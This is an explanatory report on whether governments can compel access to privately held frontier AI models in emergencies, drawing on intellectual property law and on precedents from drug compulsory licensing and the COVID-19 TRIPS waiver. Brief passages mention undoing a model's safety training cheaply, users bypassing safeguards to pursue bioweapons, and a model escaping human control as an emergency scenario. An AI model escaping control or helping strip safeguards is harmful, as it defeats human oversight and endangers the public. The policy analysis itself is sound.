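# Could states compel access to privately held frontier AI models in emergencies?

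## What a state could demand, and which legal rights stand in the way

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. Most of these companies keep their models on servers they control, sell access over a network and set the terms of use. A government that wants to use a model for ordinary work signs a contract, much like any other customer.

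In a war, an epidemic or a cyberattack, a state may want more than the developer will agree to, and it may then try to compel access, meaning to obtain use of the model by legal order. For example, a health ministry might learn during an epidemic that a developer has an unreleased model that is much better than anything on sale at proposing drugs against the new virus. The developer is holding the model back because the same skill could help someone design a pathogen. Whether the ministry can compel access depends a good deal on what it asks for, because "the model" can mean several things and different law covers each. It also depends on where the developer is.

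### The parts of a model

The core of a frontier model is its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, describes the weights as the compact, runnable product of months of engineering, curated data and spending on computing.

The weights need serving software, which feeds a user's request through them and returns the answer, and racks of specialised chips to do the arithmetic. Safeguards make the model refuse certain requests or block them. Some are trained into the weights, and others are separate filters that check requests and answers. The system also depends on the people who keep it running, and much of what they know is unwritten.

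*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight" for models whose weights the developer has not published. Compelled access is mostly a question about these models, since anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

A customer with remote access sends requests and receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can then monitor use, limit the volume, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. Once somebody else has a copy of the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy. With remote access, the ministry depends every day on the developer's cooperation, whether willing or compelled. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that conflicts over a vendor's restrictions do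 not arise when the government controls the weights.

A state that obtained a model's weights would still need the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. At reduced numerical precision, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $200,000. At its original precision, and with the longest inputs it accepts, it needs twelve, which cost roughly $300,000. Most health ministries could afford that. However, these figures cover a single installation of a model from 2024 and exclude servers, electricity and staff. A ministry serving thousands of researchers would need many such installations. Solaiman and colleagues found no public hosting figures for the closed models they compared, so a state planning to run one would have to guess how much hardware it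 would need.

The two kinds of access overlap a little, because a user can train a second model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that researchers have done this fairly easily. But the second model is an imitation of the first, and developers' terms commonly forbid distillation.

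### A ladder of demands

The ministry's possible demands form a ladder, running from what costs the developer little to what costs it everything:

1. **Information for inspection.** The ministry's experts read the developer's test results and question its engineers, without using the model.
2. **Priority in the queue.** When the servers are full, the ministry's requests run before those of other customers.
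3. **Use without the developer's usage restrictions.** The contract forbids work on dangerous pathogens, and the ministry orders the developer to drop that clause for its virologists.
4. **Retraining.** The model itself refuses questions about the virus, and the ministry orders the developer to train a version that answers them.
5. **A copy of the weights.** The developer delivers the files to a government data centre.
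6. **Know-how and staff.** The developer's engineers come along to install the model, run it and teach others to do so.
7. **Ownership.** The state takes over the model, or the company.

This ranking is only rough. Copying a model file takes less work than retraining a model, but the developer loses more, because nobody can be sure of getting the file back. Some demands are also useless in some cases. For example, priority in the queue wouldn't help this ministry, because an unreleased model has no queue.

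Inspection can be extensive. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and regularly interview employees. A state that did this would learn what a model can do before deciding whether to ask for more access. It might also discover a model it had not known about, as in the ministry's case.

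A developer can waive a usage restriction without changing the model, but removing a safeguard may require changing the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined both kinds of demand under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and judged the legal case for forced retraining weaker than the case for making a developer waive its restrictions. A state that already has the weights may not need the developer's help with retraining. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Filters that run outside the weights would not be included in the weights file.

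A state can also exercise control without gaining any access, by issuing a denial order, which stops a developer from serving some or all users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order did not let the government use either model, so a denial order is not a rung on the ladder. It can still take access away from anyone who has it. A health ministry abroad that had won remote access, by agreement or by pressure, could lose it overnight if the developer's home government issued such an order.

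### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

Patents, copyright and trade secret law protect technology in different ways. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, normally twenty years, in exchange for publishing it. Copyright protects a work, such as a text or a computer program, against copying, but does not protect the ideas and methods in it. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law protects against people who steal or leak the information, but not against someone who arrives at it independently. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) places copyright, patents and "undisclosed information" under separate headings, and a power to override one of them does not automatically extend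 to the others.

In Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin sets out which legal rights apply to the parts of an AI system in the United States. The table follows that account, but the row on safeguards and the last column are inferences from it.

| Part of the model | Main protection in US law | What a bare permission to use it would leave missing |
|---|---|---|
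| Serving software | Copyright in the code, often secrecy as well | The code itself |
| Training methods and architecture | Patents for some, secrecy for the rest | Whatever the patents omit |
| Weights | Trade secret and contract | The files |
| Training data | Trade secret and contract; at most a thin copyright in the selection | The files |
| Safeguards | As for weights or code, depending on where they sit | The files, and the reasons behind the settings |
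| Staff know-how | Trade secret and contract | The people |

Copyright probably does not cover model weights, because training generates them and no human author chooses the numbers. Bare numerical values cannot be patented either. Chambers reports that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. Henderson and Lemley had reached the same view of the law two years earlier. They reasoned that if a developer owns no copyright in what it supplies, its usage restrictions rest on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. At the time, no developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts. The restrictions therefore depend largely on the developer's ability to cut off a user's access.

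Legal protection for model weights looks no firmer outside the United States. The EU has a separate right in databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds it hard to say whether weights have the "systematic or methodical arrangement" that the right requires. *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an article on the Indian legal site The Leaflet, is more pessimistic than Chambers. It argues that trade secret law also has difficulty protecting weights, leaving contract drafting as the last real defence.

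Such thin rights mostly do not make a state's task easier, as a comparison with medicines shows. For a simple drug, the patent is the main obstacle, but it also explains how to make the drug. US law requires the patent document to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it without undue experimentation, so if a government removes the legal obstacle, a competent factory can follow the description and start work. A closed model has no published instructions of this kind. Patents on AI cover particular technical improvements, and courts have refused them for applying generic machine learning to a new field. Applicants do not have to deposit their training data either. Even with a licence to every patent the developer owns, the ministry would still have to gather data, rent a great many chips and train its own model, which takes months, too long in an epidemic. In practice,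 the developer's protection is that the files sit on its machines and few people can reach them.

Vaccines are a closer analogy to frontier models than simple drugs are. In *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*, Levine and Sarnoff (2023) studied the trade secrets surrounding COVID-19 vaccines and distinguished recorded knowledge from know-how that exists only as skill and habit. They warn that know-how may be much harder to compel, in law and in practice. A court can more easily order a company to hand over a document than order an engineer to explain things well. This distinction makes a model easier to compel than a vaccine, because the model's most valuable secret, its weights, is recorded and a technician can copy it. Running the model well may still depend on unrecorded know-how. Levine and Sarnoff also argue that TRIPS does not forbid governments to compel the sharing of trade secrets.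 If they are right, the difficulty lies in finding a domestic law that clearly grants the power.

### The legal instruments

Four instruments come up again and again in this debate, and writers often run them together.

Sharma's *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals* defines a compulsory licence as permission from a government or other legal authority for a third party to use a patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's consent. The owner normally receives payment. In the epidemic, a rival drug maker might hold such a licence.

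Under government use, the state grants the permission to itself or its contractors. A report from Boston University (2025) calls this a special kind of compulsory licence, for public and non-commercial use "by or for" the government. According to Bostyn, in *IP and access to publicly funded research results in health emergencies*, circumstances that lead to a compulsory licence in one European country call for government use in another, and even specialists find the differences hard to follow. Dutch law, for instance, has a separate provision that lets the state use a patented invention, or have others use it, when the defence of the kingdom requires it.

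When a state requisitions property, it takes the property or the use of it for a public purpose, usually temporarily. Wartime governments have requisitioned ships and buildings. When a state nationalises a company or an industry, it takes ownership, usually with no set date for returning it. Either may oblige the state to pay. The US Constitution, for example, requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

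Some of these instruments suit AI models better than others. A compulsory licence and government use both suspend an owner's right to refuse, but neither normally obliges the owner to deliver anything. That is often enough for a drug but hardly ever for a closed model. Requisition covers physical objects, so a state could take the servers. It is less suited to a copy of the weights, because the developer keeps the original and the state has no obvious way to return what it has learnt. Remote access is a service, so a state can compel it only with a power to make a company perform work. The DPA contains that kind of power, but patent law does not. Nationalisation avoids all these problems by taking over the whole company, although the engineers remain free to resign.

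### What counts as an emergency, and how far an order reaches

Each law sets its own conditions for when a state can use it, so declaring an emergency does not make every power available. Bostyn's survey of European patent law shows how widely these conditions vary. Britain's emergency provisions on government use cover conducting a war and maintaining essential supplies, but also promoting the productivity of industry. France's public-health licence does not require an emergency. It is available when a medicine is scarce, of poor quality or abnormally expensive, and urgency only excuses the minister from first seeking an amicable agreement. Germany amended its infectious-diseases law in March 2020 so that the health ministry could order the use of patented inventions for public welfare or national security. Under the draft EU crisis licence that Bostyn examined in 2024, the European Commission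 could act only after a crisis mode under another EU law had begun. TRIPS uses the terms "national emergency" and "other circumstances of extreme urgency", which *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis* (Li and Guo, 2025) describes as the route by which states can use patented medicines without prior authorisation.

The ministry therefore has to find a statute that grants the power it wants and meet that statute's test. A declared epidemic may give it powers over patents but none over trade secrets, which include the model's weights. The word "emergency" also causes confusion in writing about AI. Wasil and colleagues plan for emergencies in which an AI system is itself the danger: a model escapes human control, a foreign state steals the weights, or users bypass a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In such cases a government wants to inspect or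 stop a model, whereas the health ministry wants to use one, so a law drafted for inspecting or stopping models may not help it.

The other limit is geographic. A parliament can pass whatever laws it likes about foreign companies, but a state can normally enforce its orders only against people and assets within its reach, such as local offices, employees, bank accounts, servers and payments from local customers. Intellectual property rights are also territorial. Chambers notes that US copyright generally does not cover copying done wholly abroad, and Bostyn notes that the proposed EU licence would have had no effect outside the Union. If the developer is headquartered in the ministry's own country, its directors face fines or prosecution for refusing a valid order. If it is headquartered elsewhere, the ministry can license the developer's local patents and perhaps threaten its local business,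 but it cannot make staff in another country send a file.

A foreign state may occasionally be able to reach more than that. *CloakLM* notes that companies serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, so a copy of the weights may well be running in a country that had no part in building the model. Seizing the machines would not necessarily yield a usable copy, because the developer may have encrypted the weights or may manage to erase them first. The state is even less likely to obtain an unreleased model, since the developer is not yet serving it to customers and has little reason to send it abroad.

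## Compulsory licences for medicines, 1995 to 2020

Governments have overridden owners' rights in medicines more often than in other technologies. According to Weber and Mills (2010), forty countries granted no patents on drugs before the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, so local factories could legally copy new drugs. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, required every member to introduce drug patents, but it also let states use a patented drug without the owner's permission under certain conditions. Over the next 25 years, some governments issued licences on those terms and others only threatened to. The threats often worked too, for reasons that mostly do not apply to a closed AI model.

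### Article 31, condition by condition

Article 31 of TRIPS covers both compulsory licences and government use. It lets each country choose its grounds for overriding a patent and regulates only how the country does so. In *Intellectual Property and Vaccine Manufacturing*, Mitchell, Taubman and Samlidis (2023) compared the article's conditions with the laws of ten Asian and Pacific countries. They found that the treaty is less demanding than its critics suppose and that some national laws are stricter than the treaty. Taubman directs the WTO's intellectual property division but was writing in a personal capacity.

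A government has to consider each authorisation on its individual merits, so it probably cannot override every patent in an industry with one decree. Some WTO members feared that they would also need a separate licence for every patent on a vaccine, but Mitchell and colleagues read the rules as allowing one order to cover all the patents on a named vaccine and any number of manufacturers.

Under Article 31, whoever wants a compulsory licence must first try to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms and within a reasonable time. Cambodia sets that time at 21 working days, India at six months and Indonesia at twelve. A government may skip this step in a national emergency, in other circumstances of extreme urgency, or when the use is public and non-commercial, but it must still inform the owner. A state can therefore license a patent without an emergency if the negotiation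 requirement is met or the use is public and non-commercial.

The scope and duration of the use must be limited to its purpose, and the owner must be able to ask for the licence to end once the circumstances that justified it have gone and are unlikely to return. The licence is non-exclusive, so the owner can keep selling. Article 31 is stricter about semiconductor technology, which a state may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. This restriction would matter to a government that wanted a local factory to copy patented AI chips.

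Production under the licence must go predominantly to the domestic market. A large country can easily meet this requirement. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of India, which with 1.37 billion people could supply the rest of South Asia and all of South-East Asia, about 1.13 billion people, and still keep most of its output at home. The rule was a problem for countries without drug factories, because it stopped other countries from producing under a compulsory licence mainly to export to them.

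The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the authorisation. Rates are commonly 1% to 2% of the value of production, and the parties can dispute the amount after production has started. The owner can also have a court or another independent authority review the licence and the payment. The review does not have to delay production, and Cambodian law forbids courts to suspend a licence before deciding the case.

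Article 73 of TRIPS may provide another route. Under it, nothing in the agreement prevents a member from taking action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

### South Africa and Cipro

In 1997 South Africa had one of the highest rates of HIV infection in the world. The combination therapy that had made AIDS a manageable illness in rich countries had cost between $10,000 and $15,000 a year when it came out. That year South Africa passed a law that let its government buy brand-name drugs wherever they were cheapest and arguably allowed local copies of patented drugs. In 1998 drug companies and their trade association sued to strike the law down, which kept it out of force for three years. South Africa had not licensed anything, so the companies were contesting its power to act rather than a particular licence.

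The US government took the companies' side at first. *A Conflict of Health and Profit* (Gellman, 2000) reported that in February 1999 Vice President Al Gore warned South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, of "strong and growing domestic pressure" in Washington. The MSF Access Campaign, the medicines campaign of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), recalls that the United States withheld trade benefits and threatened sanctions. The industry also put pressure on South Africa, closing factories there and cancelling investments while the case went on, according to *Drug Makers Drop South Africa Suit Over AIDS Medicine* (Swarns, 2001).

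Protests in many countries turned opinion against the suit, and President Bill Clinton ordered his government to stop opposing African laws that widened access to AIDS drugs. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered generic versions of the therapy for about $350 a year, which made the drug companies' prices much harder to defend. The companies withdrew the case on 19 April 2001 and conceded that the law complied with international trade agreements. South Africa's health minister called the suit "costly and ultimately fruitless" in GCIS's *Drug Companies Withdraw Case Against SA Government* (2001).

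Six months later the US government was itself threatening to override a patent. After someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, it wanted a large stock of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which the German company Bayer sold under patent as Cipro. Generic manufacturers were ready to copy the drug. KFF Health News reported Senator Charles Schumer's estimate that three of them could make 60 million pills a month. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, hesitated at first because his lawyers did not believe he had the authority to override the patent, although a US statute on government use of patents arguably gave it to him.

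Canada acted first, overriding Bayer's patent on 19 October and ordering a million generic tablets. It reversed this decision four days later. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2001), Bayer had by then supplied 200,000 free tablets and promised to deliver more, at $1.30 each, within two days of an attack. Also on 23 October, Thompson said he was prepared to ask Congress for a generic version unless Bayer lowered its price. "The price is the question, not the supply," he told a congressional hearing.

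Bayer agreed to lower its price within a day. The US health department announced an order of 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77, saving $82 million (HHS, 2001). California Healthline's *Bayer to Sell Cipro to U.S. Government at 50% Discount* adds that the government could buy a second 100 million at 85 cents each and a third at 75 cents. It was still a reasonably good deal for Bayer, which kept its patent and its private market, where the average wholesale price was $4.67. Three generic manufacturers said they could have sold copies for about 40 cents each, according to KFF Health News' *HHS to Buy Cipro at Two Different Prices*.

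### The Doha Declaration

WTO ministers met in Doha, Qatar, three weeks after the Cipro deal. Brazil, India and several African countries wanted broad rights to override patents on medicines. Before the meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* reported that Thompson's threat had emboldened their negotiators. The United States had threatened to override a patent over a handful of anthrax cases, so it could hardly object to countries with millions of HIV patients doing the same.

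The WTO's *Doha Declaration*, adopted on 14 November 2001, stated that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. It affirmed that each member may grant compulsory licences, choose the grounds for them and decide what counts as a national emergency. It listed HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as examples of crises that could qualify. It also excused the least-developed countries from enforcing drug patents until 2016, a date the WTO later moved into the 2030s.

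Health campaigners welcomed the declaration, though they had wanted stronger wording. Ellen 't Hoen of MSF said that countries could now secure medicines without fear of a legal battle. She was right about the law, but a trading partner can apply pressure without going to court. Countries with little or no drug industry still could not make much use of a compulsory licence, and the ministers told the TRIPS Council to find a solution by the end of 2002.

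### The export route and its one shipment

The solution was a waiver in August 2003, which became a permanent amendment, Article 31bis, in 2017. It lifts the domestic-market rule for drugs that a country without enough manufacturing capacity needs to import. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and licenses any patent in force in its own territory. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make only that amount. The manufacturer has to export all of it, mark the product to prevent diversion to richer markets, and publish the quantities on a website. The United States, Japan, Canada and the European Union's members were among those that said they would not import drugs under the system.

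Only one country has completed an import this way. In 2004 the Canadian company Apotex agreed to make Apo-TriAvir, a pill combining three HIV drugs. Canada's legislation limited exports to a list of approved medicines, and the cabinet did not add this one until September 2005. The health department took about six months to review the pill and finished in mid-2006. No country asked for it until July 2007, when Rwanda notified the WTO that it intended to import 15.6 million tablets. Canada granted the licence on 19 September, but Rwanda still had to hold a public tender, which Apotex won in May 2008. The first tablets left Canada in September 2008 and the last a year later.

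Canada and Apotex blamed different things for the delay. In a 2010 statement reproduced in KEI's *Canada’s Intervention to TRIPS Council*, Canada argued that the licensing procedure had worked well and had taken just over two months of the project's roughly three and a half years. Reviewing the drug, waiting for a buyer, the tender and manufacturing took the rest. Apotex (2008) called the regime too complex and complained that a company had to repeat the process for every country's request.

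Canada's figure is correct for the formal procedure, but it omits some of the delay the rules caused. Weber and Mills found that Apotex had spent about six months in informal talks with the patent owners before Rwanda came forward, because Canadian law required it to seek their consent first, even in an emergency. The company also needed a named country before it could get a licence, while a country would normally hold a tender before naming a supplier. The rules also partly caused the year's wait for a buyer. Governments told MSF that they did not want to identify themselves as importers because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank.

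Another, simpler reason for the lack of demand was that Rwanda was already importing generic versions of the same drug from India, as an MSF campaigner pointed out to Cronin. Mitchell and colleagues note that most purchases do not need the export route, because a country can usually buy from a country where the drug is not patented, negotiate a lower price or find a licensed generic. The single shipment in all those years therefore does not prove that the system is useless, but it shows that states should not rely on it when they need medicines quickly.

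### Licences issued in Thailand, Brazil and India

Thailand went further than most countries. Between November 2006 and January 2008, its health ministry authorised generic versions of seven patented medicines: two for HIV, one for heart disease and four for cancer. The first was efavirenz, an HIV drug from Merck that cost about 1,400 baht per patient per month. The ministry expected to pay about 800 baht for a generic, and it set Merck's royalty at 0.5% of sales. It set the same rate for Kaletra, an HIV combination from Abbott that cost about $2,200 a year. Abbott later offered Kaletra at $1,000 a year.

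Abbott also retaliated in March 2007 by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration. The US government put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, the more serious of its two annual lists of countries that it believes protect intellectual property poorly. Weber and Mills observe that a listing hampers trade talks with the United States and worries other developing countries that are considering a licence. By 2009 the US government was praising a new Thai government for planning to reduce the uncertainty its predecessor had caused.

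Brazil threatened to issue compulsory licences for years before it issued one. In 2001 it announced that it would have nelfinavir, an HIV drug, made locally, and Roche cut the price by 40%. The same year, the United States dropped a WTO complaint against a part of Brazil's patent law that allowed licences when the patent owner did not manufacture in the country. In 2007 Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 a tablet for efavirenz, another HIV drug. Merck offered a 30% discount, but President Lula da Silva turned it down and on 4 May signed a licence with a royalty of 1.5%. Brazil then began importing tablets from India at about 45 cents each. Merck called the decision an expropriation that would discourage research into diseases of the developing world. Brazil's state laboratory did not deliver its first efavirenz until 2009, even though the patent was public and the drug was an ordinary tablet.

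India did not rely on an emergency to grant its only compulsory licence. Bayer sold sorafenib, a drug for liver and kidney cancer, for about 280,000 rupees a month, then roughly $5,500. Natco, an Indian company, asked Bayer for a licence, did not get one and applied to the patent office. In March 2012 the controller of patents ruled that Bayer was supplying too few patients, charging a price the public could not reasonably afford and not working the invention in India. He licensed Natco to sell the drug for 8,800 rupees a month and pay Bayer 6% of sales. A year later, an appeal board raised the royalty to 7%. Bayer took the case as far as the Supreme Court and lost, and Natco kept its licence throughout.

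The table lists these cases alongside the threats. It omits South Africa because the dispute there was about a law rather than a particular drug.

| Case | Licence | Price before | Price after | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Cipro, 2001 | Threatened | $1.77 a tablet | $0.95 | None |
| Brazil, nelfinavir, 2001 | Threatened | Roche's price | 40% lower | None |
| Thailand, efavirenz, 2006 | Issued | 1,400 baht a month | About 800 baht (expected) | 0.5% |
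| Thailand, Kaletra, 2007 | Issued | $2,200 a year | $1,000 (Abbott's offer) | 0.5% |
| Brazil, efavirenz, 2007 | Issued | $1.59 a tablet | About $0.45 | 1.5% |
| India, sorafenib, 2012 | Issued | 280,000 rupees a month | 8,800 rupees | 6%, later 7% |

The two threats cut prices by 40% and 46%, while the licences in Brazil and India cut them by 72% and 97%. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because a company that settles needs to offer only enough to make the government drop its plan, while a generic manufacturer sells at close to cost. A government that settles also gets the drug from an experienced supplier and avoids royalties and a lawsuit.

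### What made a threat credible

Threatening a compulsory licence lowers a medicine's price only if the company believes the government can and would carry out the threat. Whether companies believed this depended mostly on three things.

The first was a published patent, which for a simple drug doubles as a recipe, so the government needed nothing more from the owner.

The threat of a compulsory licence also depended on somebody being able to copy the drug. Thompson could point to manufacturers that were ready to start, and Brazil and Thailand had state drug makers and suppliers in India. In 2005, amid fears of an avian influenza pandemic, several governments signalled that they would license Roche's antiviral Tamiflu. According to Sharma, none of them obtained extra supply that way, because the drug was hard to make and most local manufacturers lacked the facilities. Supply grew only when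 Roche sub-licensed companies in China and India. Sharma counts this as a success for voluntary licensing, though the threats may well have helped persuade Roche to sub-license.

The government must also be able to withstand retaliation. The United States had little to fear when it threatened Bayer. Thailand kept issuing licences even after it lost access to new drugs. The countries that refused to be named in an import request judged that they could not withstand retaliation, which was probably sensible for small economies that depend on aid. Some of this pressure continued long after the Doha declaration. Kavanagh (2013), in *Notice of Intent to Testify*, representing the campaign group Health GAP, told the US trade office that listing countries over their medicines policy violated "both the spirit and the letter" of the declaration.

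Clear legal authority seems to have mattered less. Thompson's lawyers doubted that he could override the patent, but Bayer had to consider that a frightened Congress might give him the power within days.

A health ministry that wanted a closed AI model would lack the first two of these advantages. It would have no other supplier, so it would have to threaten the developer directly. The parallel with medicines is mainly political, and it includes the risk of retaliation. Abbott kept seven new medicines out of Thailand, and an AI developer could likewise decline to offer its next model in a country that had seized an earlier one.

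### The case against these licences and the case for them

Drug companies' first argument against compulsory licences is that they weaken the incentive to develop new medicines. A medicine can cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade to develop, but is cheap to copy. The companies argue that if governments can override the patent whenever a drug becomes important, investors will put their money elsewhere, and royalties of one or two per cent will not bring them back. How much compulsory licensing actually affects research spending is a separate question.

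The industry's second argument is that patents are rarely the main obstacle. In the Canadian debate, its representatives said poor countries lacked clinics and health workers more than they lacked generic drugs. Sharma adds that compulsory licences do not transfer know-how or build factories, and that Brazil's threats to issue them in the early 2000s brought short-term price cuts but left the country dependent on imports. She prefers voluntary licences, in which the owner also trains the manufacturer and helps it with quality control and regulators. Her best evidence is a 2019 study of hepatitis C treatment. The American company Gilead had licensed its new drug to generic manufacturers from 2014, and the study found that treatment rose significantly more in the countries those licences covered than in comparable countries without them.

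Health advocates argue that the right to life-saving treatment ranks above intellectual property. South Africa's health minister said that markets "have no inbuilt conscience". On incentives, advocates argue that a patent attracts little or no research where patients are too poor to pay, so enforcing it there leads to deaths and brings few new drugs. On clinics, Weber and Mills reply that a country can improve its health service and buy cheaper drugs at the same time, as Brazil did. They report that the price of the first generation of HIV drugs fell by 99% after 2000, and cite an estimate that prices drop by 70% to 90% once three or more generic companies compete.

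The advocates' argument is more convincing than the industry's for simple tablets, because the price cuts were large and several followed directly from a compulsory licence or the threat of one. The industry's point about know-how is stronger for products that are hard to make, such as Tamiflu. But the hepatitis C study does not show that voluntary licences can replace compulsory ones. It compared countries that Gilead's licences covered with countries they did not, and Gilead had chosen which countries to cover.

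## The COVID-19 dispute over waiving intellectual property rules

A compulsory licence usually covers one product in one country. In October 2020, after about a million people had died of COVID-19 but before any vaccine was on the market, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend whole sections of TRIPS for all members. Their request covered trade secrets as well as patents, which makes it a closer precedent for AI models than the earlier disputes over pills.

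### What India and South Africa proposed

*Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), the proposal India and South Africa made to the WTO (IP/C/W/669), would have suspended the TRIPS sections on copyright, industrial designs, patents and undisclosed information. Undisclosed information covers trade secrets and the test data that companies give to regulators. The suspension would have applied to anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, including masks and ventilators. The two countries left the number of years blank, but wanted the suspension to last until most of the world's population was immune.

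India and South Africa included undisclosed information in their waiver proposal because Article 31 of TRIPS lets states override only patents. A government could license every patent on a vaccine and still have a duty under TRIPS to let the maker sue anyone who had improperly obtained its manufacturing records. The two countries argued that states had few ways around such rights. They also called the procedure for exporting products made under compulsory licences cumbersome and slow.

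The word "waiver" is a little misleading. De Beer and De Koker (2024) explain in *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property, technology transfer* that the proposal would have released governments from their treaty obligations without cancelling any patents. Each government would then have had to change its own law before a local factory could benefit. The proposal also would not have required companies to hand anything over.

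In May 2021 a larger group of sponsors, including the African Group and the least-developed countries, submitted a revised proposal, *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (WTO, 2021). It still covered the same four sections of the agreement but limited the waiver to "health products and technologies" and set a minimum duration of three years.

### The case for a waiver and the case against

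Supporters of the waiver argued that a handful of companies could not supply the whole world quickly, so more factories had to start production. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a vaccine plant needs to know that nobody will sue it, and separate licences could hardly assure it of that across four kinds of intellectual property right and dozens of export markets. A collective waiver also offered political protection. The proposal would have barred members from challenging one another at the WTO over measures that complied with it, and a state acting alongside a hundred others would have been harder to punish than Thailand was in 2007.

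Opponents replied that intellectual property was the reason the vaccines existed. Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, wrote in an open letter that a waiver would discourage others from taking big risks (Liu 2023, *Beyond Compulsory Licensing*). He also predicted that new manufacturers would scramble for scarce ingredients and that inexperienced ones could make unsafe vaccines. Addor, a senior official of the Swiss patent office, conceded in *How (Not) to Sleepwalk into the Next Pandemic!* (2023) that vaccines were in short supply at first, but pointed to the hundreds of development and manufacturing partnerships that had formed around the world.

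Opponents could also argue that the existing rules worked. Li and Guo cite research finding that 89 countries used the flexibilities in TRIPS 176 times between 2001 and 2016, and that about 60% of those cases were compulsory licences.

The argument about ingredients was a good one in early 2021, when a new plant might have taken supplies from an experienced one, but it weakened as output grew. Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver* cites a figure from the American biotechnology trade group BIO that companies made more than 11 billion doses in 2021, enough for two shots for every adult. But it also cites a 2022 WHO count that the African region had received 632 million doses, about 40% of what it needed to vaccinate 70% of its people. Some of that gap had other causes, such as weak health services and misinformation, which a Canadian official blamed for low vaccination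 rates when a parliamentary committee asked about the waiver.

### How the United States, the EU and China moved

More than 100 countries and territories supported the original proposal, according to *Barriers to COVID-19 Health Products in Low-and Middle-Income Countries*. The United States, Britain, the EU, Switzerland, Japan and several other rich states opposed it. Three-quarters of the WTO's members, then 123 of 164, can grant a waiver by vote, but the organisation normally works by consensus. A small group could therefore hold up the proposal indefinitely.

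The United States changed its position first. On 5 May 2021 Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, announced that she supported waiving intellectual property protection for COVID-19 vaccines. She did not extend that support to tests or treatments. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, opposed the idea almost immediately. Her successor, Olaf Scholz, still objected in March 2022 and suggested moving vaccine factories to poorer countries instead.

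The EU proposed instead to make compulsory licences easier to use, and the eventual decision drew largely on a European text. From late 2021 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, held informal talks with the EU, India, South Africa and the United States, a group that IISD's *TRIPS Waiver Negotiations Go Down to the Wire* calls "the Quad". A draft of their compromise leaked in March 2022.

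China supported the proposal but did not co-sponsor it, according to *States, global power and access to medicines*. It made vaccines for export and objected to draft wording that would have excluded it because of its share of world vaccine exports, but it said publicly that it would not use the decision. Under the compromise described in IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022), every developing country was eligible, but those that could already make COVID-19 vaccines were "encouraged" to promise not to take part.

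### What the June 2022 decision changed

Ministers adopted the compromise on 17 June 2022, twenty months after the first proposal. The table compares the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) with the two earlier texts.

| | October 2020 proposal | May 2021 revision | June 2022 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Copyright, designs, patents, undisclosed information | The same four | Patents |
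| Products | Anything used against COVID-19 | Health products and technologies for COVID-19 | COVID-19 vaccines and their ingredients and processes |
| Who could use it | All WTO members | All WTO members | Developing countries |
| Duration | Left blank | At least three years | Five years, to June 2027 |
| Payment to the owner | Not required | Not required | Required |

The decision lifts only one rule, the requirement that production under a compulsory licence mainly supply the home market. An eligible country may export any share of its vaccines to other eligible countries, which must make reasonable efforts to prevent re-export. Most of the other clauses confirm what TRIPS arguably already allowed. For example, a government may act by executive order or emergency decree even if it has no compulsory licensing law, and it need not negotiate with the patent owner first. It may also consider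 a vaccine programme's humanitarian purpose when setting the owner's payment.

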